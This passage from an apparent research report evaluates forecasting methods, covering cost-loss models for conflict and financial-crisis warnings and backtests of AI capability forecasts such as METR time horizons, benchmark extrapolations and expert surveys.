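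Mueller and Rauh assume that an outbreak causes $100 billion of damage in total, and that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and prevents one in four imminent outbreaks. In a more pessimistic version, the intervention prevents one in twenty. These assumptions give the following cost-loss ratios.

| | Works 1 time in 4 | Works 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-loss ratio | 4% | 20% |
| Best threshold in the backtest | 4.7% | about 20% |
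| False alarms that one correct warning can pay for | 24 | 4 |

Mueller and Rauh found the best thresholds after seeing the outcomes. This probably exaggerates the savings only slightly, because a policymaker could have come close to those thresholds by calculating the cost-loss ratios beforehand.

In the 2022 journal version, Mueller and Rauh estimate savings of over $1 trillion with ineffective interventions and $13 trillion with effective ones, compared with never intervening before a conflict. Never intervening is a fair comparison for the costs above, because intervening in every country every month would cost more than it saved. Outbreaks follow about 3.8% of the months in the data, so each $1 billion spent this way would avert about $0.94 billion of damage, even with the more effective interventions.

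The damage figure is much harder to accept. The data contain 2,112 outbreaks, which at $100 billion each would have cost $211 trillion, more than twice the world's economic output in 2020. Mueller and Rauh cite a World Bank estimate that Syria lost $226 billion of output in its civil war by the end of 2016. They note that this is only a small part of the war's total cost, but they assign almost half that amount to a month with one battle death. Their method also counts some damage twice if the $100 billion includes the cost of later relapses, as a total over time should, because each relapse adds another $100 billion as a new outbreak.

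### Preventing later rounds of violence

The 2021 model treats each month as a separate decision, although a country that falls into violence often stays there or relapses. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, a 2024 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mueller, Rauh and colleagues estimate the value of avoiding this trap. They use the forecasts to sort countries into 12 stages of risk, and count how often each stage followed another between January 2000 and April 2023. In a simplified version with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being there a quarter later. A country in high violence can return to very low risk only by passing through periods of high risk.

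A policymaker in this model decides repeatedly whether to intervene. If $D(s)$ is the damage in stage $s$, $C(s)$ the cost of intervening and $V(s)$ the total expected cost from now on, the problem has roughly this form:

$$V(s) = D(s) + \min\Big\{\beta\sum_{s'} P_0(s'\mid s)\,V(s'),\;\; C(s) + \beta\sum_{s'} P_1(s'\mid s)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of moving to each stage without and with the intervention, and $\beta$ discounts future costs. This is the cost-loss rule, except that the loss also includes all later rounds of violence and the cost of responding to them.

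The damage includes emergency aid, $900,000 for each death, $100 for each refugee, and lost economic output, which reaches 9.2% of GDP for a year spent in the worst stage. Prevention costs at least $3 per person per year, and more where the model predicts more deaths. Under the highest cost assumption, prevention in a country the size of Pakistan costs $164 million a quarter at low risk and $9.45 billion a quarter in the worst stage.

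Under the paper's middle assumptions, each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries already in high violence. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16. The underlying forecasts were made on a rolling basis, but the returns come from a simulation, not a backtest. Mueller and colleagues used the whole period to estimate how countries move between stages, then assumed the same patterns would continue.

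The paper's weakest assumption is that prevention succeeds in 2%, 5% or 10% of cases, with 5% as the middle value. It supports this with evidence that conflict deaths fell by about 9% after governments' budget balances unexpectedly improved by at least 1.5% of GDP. That fall is similar to the effect of a 10% success rate in the model. Paying for such an improvement through grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya, far more than $3, although the grants would also bring other benefits. The results also depend heavily on counting lost growth. Without it, and with the most pessimistic assumptions, prevention pays in only 4 of the 12 stages.

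Another problem is that the simulation assumes governments can choose countries from monthly forecasts and start a policy within a quarter. According to EUISS, the EU's warning system covers the next one to four years because it is meant to guide slow measures such as education and youth employment programmes.

The headline returns do not measure the value of the forecasts either. If prevention saves more than it costs on average at every level of risk, a government could save money by paying for it everywhere, without any forecast. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of the forecasts separately, at more than 60% of GDP in a model where a policymaker can act early to prevent conflict or late to de-escalate it. It also finds that being able to act late weakens the incentive to act early.

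All these savings depend on somebody acting on the warnings. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* reports that early warnings often do not lead to adequate action because of weak political will, institutional inertia and unclear accountability.

The forecasts can be useful without identifying the next war. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, partly because such events are rare and leaders can act on impulse. But under Mueller and Rauh's more hopeful assumptions, acting on a warning is worthwhile even if such warnings are wrong 19 times out of 20.

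### Financial crises without a price

Central banks face a similar choice before a financial crisis, but the cost of a false alarm, such as needless limits on lending, is hard to express in dollars. Alessi and Detken (2011) asked how much a policymaker would mind each kind of error. They tested possible warning signs of costly booms and busts in asset prices in 18 OECD countries between 1970 and 2007. An indicator gives a warning when it passes a threshold, and its loss is

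$$L = \theta \times \text{share of crises missed} + (1-\theta)\times\text{share of quiet periods with a false alarm}$$

where $\theta$ is the weight on missed crises. A policymaker who ignores the indicator can get a loss of $\theta$ by never acting or $1-\theta$ by always acting, so the indicator is useful only if its loss is below the smaller of the two. Global measures of money and credit were among the best indicators, provided the policymaker did not care much more about one kind of error than the other.

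Error rates can hide how many false alarms an indicator gives. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 quarters precede a crisis, and an indicator gives a warning in 35 of those 50 and in 190 of the 950 quiet quarters. It misses 30% of the pre-crisis quarters and gives false alarms in 20% of the quiet ones. With equal weights on the two rates, its loss is 0.25, half the 0.5 from ignoring it. But equal weights treat one missed quarter as being as bad as 19 false alarms, because there are 19 times as many quiet quarters. A policymaker who thinks a missed quarter is only as bad as one false alarm would do better to ignore the indicator, which gives 190 false alarms to catch 35 quarters.

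Sarlin (2013) corrected for this by multiplying each share by how often that kind of period occurs, and rescaled the benefit in the same way as relative value. If a missed quarter is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the indicator in the example saves 35 × 9 − 190 = 125 units out of a possible 450, a relative value of 28%. It breaks even when a missed quarter is about 5.4 times as bad.

This method still needs enough crises to choose a threshold. A banking crisis often hits many countries at once, so 18 countries in the same crisis provide much less evidence than 18 separate crises. A tester should also fix $\theta$ before comparing indicators.

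### What carries over to AI

Mueller and Rauh counted 2,112 outbreaks of conflict by the same rule over three decades, and FEWS NET rates many of the same places on the same five-point scale three times a year. AI forecasters have no comparable record, because developers replace benchmarks once models reach the top score, and serious AI incidents are rare and have little in common. Relief agencies also know what it costs to deliver food or cash, but there is no standard estimate of the cost of delaying an AI model's release.

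The lack of prices is the smallest of these gaps. Mueller and Rauh had to assume both the cost and the effectiveness of prevention, and policymakers in finance can do without dollar figures. An AI company could do the same by stating how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one serious incident. A tester could then report which forecasts would have been worth following at that ratio.

Testers can also separate the hard cases from the easy ones without new data. Conflict looks easy to predict because it tends to persist, and a forecaster who predicts more incidents from a product that had several last month is relying on the same pattern. Testers should therefore score the first incident of a new kind separately.

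Forecast errors can also help show whether an action worked. Mueller and colleagues describe research on power-sharing agreements between opposing groups, which found that year-ahead forecasts made just before the agreements were systematically too pessimistic. The forecasts estimated how much violence would occur without an agreement, so the lower level of actual violence suggests that the agreements helped. An AI company could compare the number of incidents it records after adding a safeguard with the number it forecast before adding it. It would need to show that similar forecasts were accurate when it added no safeguard, because a forecaster who always expects too many incidents would make any safeguard look effective.

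## Statistical capability forecasts tested on later models

Statistical forecasters of AI capabilities usually fit a curve to the scores of the best models so far and extend it. Pimpale and colleagues compare six ways of doing this in a backtest that covers only short gaps between models. Enough time has now passed to check their longer live forecasts and to backtest the best-known trend in the field, METR's time horizon.

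### Six ways to draw the curve

The six methods start from either a model's release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. They predict the model's score on six benchmarks of mostly exam-style questions. In the one-step version, a single S-shaped curve leads from the starting variable $x$ to the score $y$:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The S-shape keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Pimpale and colleagues fitted this curve only to frontier models. They counted a model as frontier if no earlier model had scored higher or, for fits against compute, if no model trained with less compute had scored higher.

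The two-step version first estimates a model's general ability $z$ with a straight line, then converts ability into a score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

They tried two measures of ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The other is the first principal component of benchmark scores, the weighted combination that best captures the differences among models. To avoid leakage, they excluded the benchmark they were predicting and calculated the weights only from data available at each cutoff.

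The table gives the root-mean-square error on frontier models, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two-step methods that start from the date did best, although the one-step method can produce every curve that they can. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, which is also an S-curve in $x$. The two-step methods' advantage must come from the data. The one-step method fits the whole curve to a handful of frontier models, whereas the two-step methods use every model to fit the relationship between ability and score. An extra step can also make forecasts worse, and going from compute to Elo to score gave the worst result of all.

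The backtest is weak evidence for ranking the methods. Each test contains few frontier models, and some test periods last only two months, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a no-change baseline, such as repeating the best score so far. The backtest suggests that date-based forecasts were typically wrong by about 10 points over a few months, but it provides almost no evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

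### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published live forecasts for three agent benchmarks, looking almost a year ahead. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This method came second in the backtest, but they used it because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating and most developers no longer disclose training compute.

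The forecasts cover two levels of elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model with better tools, better prompts or more computing time. The low-elicitation forecast assumes a simple agent program, while the high-elicitation forecast is based on the best results on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result by the end of 2025 |
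|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, experts score 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The software forecast was 6 points too high. That error is small compared with the effect of elicitation, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% with the simple program to 62.2% with the best public one. A forecast of no progress beyond 62.2% would have been 19 points too low.

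A model may not have been able to reach 87% without having seen some of the problems in training. In February 2026, OpenAI reported auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which leaves a maximum score of roughly 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass even a faulty test. A score near the maximum is therefore a poor measure of skill at software repair, and the forecast's small error is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecast predicted that skill well.

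The other two forecasts were too low, by 16 points on Cybench and 0.40 on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models released before reasoning models became widespread. The RE-Bench comparison is also unfair to them, because their forecast assumed little elicitation and the result comes from a well-tuned agent. Later results also do not always cover the same set of tasks.

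The forecast was for the best agents to match the experts' score on RE-Bench around December 2026, but they did so about a year earlier. The 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the actual date, but at almost eight years it was too wide to help anyone decide when to have safeguards ready.

These forecasts all extend the same line through Elo ratings from the same starting date. If that line was too shallow, every forecast would be too low, so the three results are closer to one test than to three independent ones.

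### Replaying the time-horizon trend

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its probability of success $p$ on software tasks that take skilled humans a time $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

When $p$ is one half, the logarithm of the horizon is $\alpha/\beta$, which gives the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

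A simple replay starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 207 days. The forecast for a model released $n$ days later is $60 \times 2^{n/207}$ minutes.

| Model | Days later | Trend forecast (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | Trend too low by a factor of | No-change forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
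| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 214 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 320 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 | 719 | 3.8 | 12 |

The trend was much more accurate than assuming no change, but it predicted only about half the doublings that occurred. It predicted that a model would reach GPT-5's horizon seven months later than GPT-5 did, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon thirteen months later than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

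The estimates on the right of the table are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the task set contains few very long tasks, and many of those have guessed rather than measured human times. The forecast of 191 minutes, just over three hours, lies below the whole interval. The starting point matters as much. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 90 minutes, every forecast in the table rises by half. A line fitted through many models would depend less on any one of them.

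METR also changed how it measures. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's first estimate for GPT-5, 137 minutes, which was only about a third above the same forecast of 104 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced some tasks and added longer ones, which raised the GPT-5 estimate to 214 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose less, from the 4 hours 50 minutes quoted in AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) to 5 hours 20 minutes.

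A further change in March, which corrected a mistake in the statistical model, cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If the full cut applies to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, their horizons fall to 171 and 256 minutes, and the forecasts were too low by a factor of about 1.7. A strict backtest would use one fixed version of the data for the forecast and state in advance which version will supply the outcome. Here that choice alone changes the error for GPT-5 from a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

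METR did not remeasure the models from before 2023, but when it combined their old estimates with the new ones, the doubling time of the long-run trend was still 196 days.

### The faster trend, with and without hindsight

METR's revised data gave a doubling time of 89 days for the time horizons of models released since 2024. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives 215 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's estimate of 214. This match is not a successful forecast, because GPT-5 was one of the models used to calculate the rate. The same calculation gives 503 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, far above METR's estimate of 320, even though that model was also used to calculate the rate.

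The 89-day rate is a forecast for models released after METR published it in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week later. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September, and METR published a new update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at tasks that take people about a work week. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and applies both rates.

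| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 6.8 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours | 48 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't show which of the two rates is more accurate, because both forecasts fall within its wide interval. By September the forecasts differed enough to compare the rates, and the faster rate's forecast was much closer to the outcome. This is a single comparison, and its outcome is rounded and second-hand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also changed its tasks again, adding longer and more open-ended ones.

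Two other extensions of the slower trend also look too low, with dates about half a year to a year late if the November figure is right. Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In April, Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a doubling every six or seven months would put 40-hour tasks in 2027.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum analysis of the January data, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Developers could at first increase reinforcement learning very quickly because they had spent little on it. Faisal gives the doubling time in METR's November update as roughly 3.6 months (110 days). That is longer than 89 days but much shorter than the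 long-run trend, so most of the predicted slowdown has yet to appear.

One trend forecast proved too low within months. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, later put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is imprecise because GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the wider range is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

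### A close fit that did not last

The data might still show a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential curve. The S-curve reached its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, on 6 June 2025.

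The comparison behind this apparently decisive win was uneven. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise the squared error in minutes. METR's line minimises the error in the logarithm of minutes, so predicting half the true horizon counts equally whether that horizon is one minute or two hours. In plain minutes, the last few models account for most of the total error, and the S-curve can bend to fit them. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that both errors come from data already used to fit the curves.

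A better test is to compare the S-curve's ceiling with later models. The paper does not give the ceiling as a number, but an S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is in early June 2025. On the old task set, METR had measured o3, from April 2025, at 92 minutes and Grok 4, from July, at 110. The curve should therefore be near 100 minutes at the inflection point, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the paper's data and scored 290 minutes on the same task set, exceeding the ceiling before the paper appeared in February 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came later, even the lower end of the interval was 318 minutes.

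Ge and colleagues did not present the curve as a prediction. They wanted to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their more interesting argument concerns where the exponential comes from. They propose that a model's horizon is roughly a product,

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

where $b$ is the strength of the underlying language model at date $d$, $r$ is the quality of its trained reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The $\gamma$s are constants. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. A straight line on METR's chart might then reflect a series of inventions that happened to arrive on time, and it would end when the next one didn't.

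This version puts the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026, then flatten. METR's November update is therefore an early test, and so far the plateau has not appeared. But the test covers only a few months, and the lack of a plateau would not refute the theory if developers have meanwhile found something new that works as well as reasoning did. The theory would be more useful for forecasting if it specified beforehand what counts as a new invention.

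### Four curves through the same points

Even a careful statistical comparison may not distinguish between growth curves. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's data with item-response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions. He let each task have its own difficulty and found that four different curves for the growth of ability over time fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of the stated length.

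| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (steady doubling of the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss compared the four shapes with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model would predict each result from all the others. The score guards against choosing a curve with too many adjustable parameters. But the other results include some from later models, so it mostly tests how well a curve predicts missing results within the observed period, not how well it predicts future results, which is where the four shapes differ.

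In the comments, a METR researcher objected that Moss had used only the revised data, and guessed that the curved shapes would fit the earlier models poorly. Moss refitted all four shapes with the older models included. They still fitted about equally well, although a bend in the data around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hard to fit with any smooth curve. Anyone making a forecast for 2030 therefore has to choose a shape for other reasons, such as whether they expect AI systems to speed up AI research.

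The outcome used to test a forecast can itself depend heavily on a statistical model. METR puts the 80% horizon of what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes. Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a task drawn at random, because some short tasks are very hard for AI models. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons for random tasks were so short because the human completion times for many tasks are only guesses, and Moss had counted the errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty. A forecast of the 80% horizon would pass or fail depending on which of these estimates the tester used. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem, so it is the better target for a backtest.

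### What an extra doubling means

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in METR's equation with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$, the same for all models, and let the data determine its shape:

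$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks that take people anywhere in that range are about equally hard for AI models. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both improvements are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

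To test whether the new curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian hid one fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the hidden tasks. Their estimates beat the baseline on all 12 measures, mostly because of improvements for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates. The replay from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon starts above the flat region, so the new curve should change it little. It could have a larger effect on a long-run trend that includes the GPT-4 generation, because a small gain in ability could quickly raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15.

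Nguyen and Fithian also found that a simple ability score, rescaled, reproduces METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than the current set's maximum of about 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI models than two-day tasks, horizons will rise sharply without much extra ability, and a forecaster who predicted ability correctly could still get the horizon badly wrong.

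### Looking for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues built a combined capability scale from benchmark scores rather than human completion times. It gives model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and predicts a score of $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Nguyen and Fithian note, its points are harder to interpret than hours, but it can draw on many more benchmarks.

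Epoch tested for an acceleration by comparing one straight line through the leading models' scores with two lines that meet at a break. It placed the break in April 2024, after which progress was about 90% faster, at roughly 15 points a year. Finding an old acceleration this way is easier than noticing a new one. If the pace rises from 8 points a year to 15, the best model after three months is less than 2 points above the old line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that re-examines METR's data on Anthropic, reports that two versions of the same Anthropic model can differ by that much. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could hardly have told the new trend from one unusually good model. A rolling-origin test would show when Epoch's method would first have detected the acceleration, and how many false alarms it would have raised before then.

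The same question arose in November 2026 about a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew partly on the capabilities of models that Anthropic had not released. According to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). The commentary concedes that the public models alone would also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

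dprkay redrew METR's chart with several different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the details could help competitors speed up their own research.

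OpenAI's own version of the index shows a smaller change. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The line in METR's chart of Anthropic rises by about 29 points a year. Over the next year, the gap between the 14-point and 29-point lines will grow by 15 points, far more than the difference between two versions of one model. Forecasters who disagree about the acceleration could record both predictions now and score them in late 2027.

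### Benchmark tasks and real work

An accurate time-horizon forecast predicts success only on tasks like METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

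Applying METR's equation to these rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives a rough 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The March figure is little better than a guess because it is shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. These figures imply a doubling about every five months, close to METR's pace. But both horizons are much shorter than the roughly 40 hours that the best models reach on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, and OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

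The gap is wider for reliable performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. It attributes the error to the selection of benchmark tasks, which must have a clear result that can be checked automatically, whereas real work is messier.

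METR's November update contains some evidence for that explanation. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A company could have used the 89-day trend to predict the September result on METR's tasks quite well and still have badly overestimated how much research it could hand over to its agents.

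## How people's forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

People have also forecast many of these benchmark scores using their own judgement, and enough results are now available to grade their forecasts. These were live forecasts, so grading them doesn't require guessing what the forecasters could have known.

### A survey about 2025

The most useful set of forecasts comes from AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes its survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, so most respondents probably followed AI closely. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organisers, reports that half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers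 by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
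| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

Revenue here means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Public concern is the share of Americans who tell the polling company Gallup that computers or advancing technology are the country's most important problem.

On all five benchmarks, the survey's median forecast was much closer to the result than a forecast of no change. But on the two benchmarks that allow a fair comparison with a trend line, Pimpale and colleagues' extrapolations (87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench) were slightly closer than the survey's forecasts.

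The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through the survey, raising the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after. The combined median happened to be close to the actual result. The later group also started from a high figure, since the 24% came from OpenAI's own test and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 19%.

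The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought the cybersecurity tasks would stay hard, without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, which might draw attention to how much their models could help attackers. The organisers also contributed to the error by giving 35% as the best score so far, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Respondents forecast 62%, which was 27 points above the figure they were given. If they had added 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

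SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that its coding problems suited reasoning models and that companies were competing for high scores on it. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. Epoch doubted that faulty problems were the cause, but OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found enough faulty problems to make a score of 88% very hard to reach unless a model had memorised answers.

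Two of the results are less reliable than they look. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result are partly about different tests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks in the survey question, and Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure and remove about 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

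Respondents also expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it hardly changed. A few expected job losses and safety worries to push it above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a round number.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained it, which suggests good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. Because everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, this amounts to seven tests of calibration, however many people took part.

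The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts gives no reason to expect human-level machines by 2030, the respondents' median date, rather than later. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected them sooner. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that helped design the survey, says the accurate forecasts would "naively" suggest that the machines are on track for 2030.

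### The surprises of 2021 to 2025

The common belief that forecasters underestimate AI comes largely from earlier studies, many of which compare experts with superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned that label by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament on geopolitics.

In an early tournament in 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI statistics, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the average Brier score by then was 0.146, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, which is an easy baseline to beat. If 18% of the questions had resolved yes, someone who answered 18% every time would have scored about the same as the forecasters.

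Forecasters then began to miss by wide margins. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast AI systems' scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Both experts and superforecasters had thought it very unlikely that the systems would score as high as they did. Superforecasters missed by the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved.

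The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a larger tournament. In 2022, it asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and included several questions on AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
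| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
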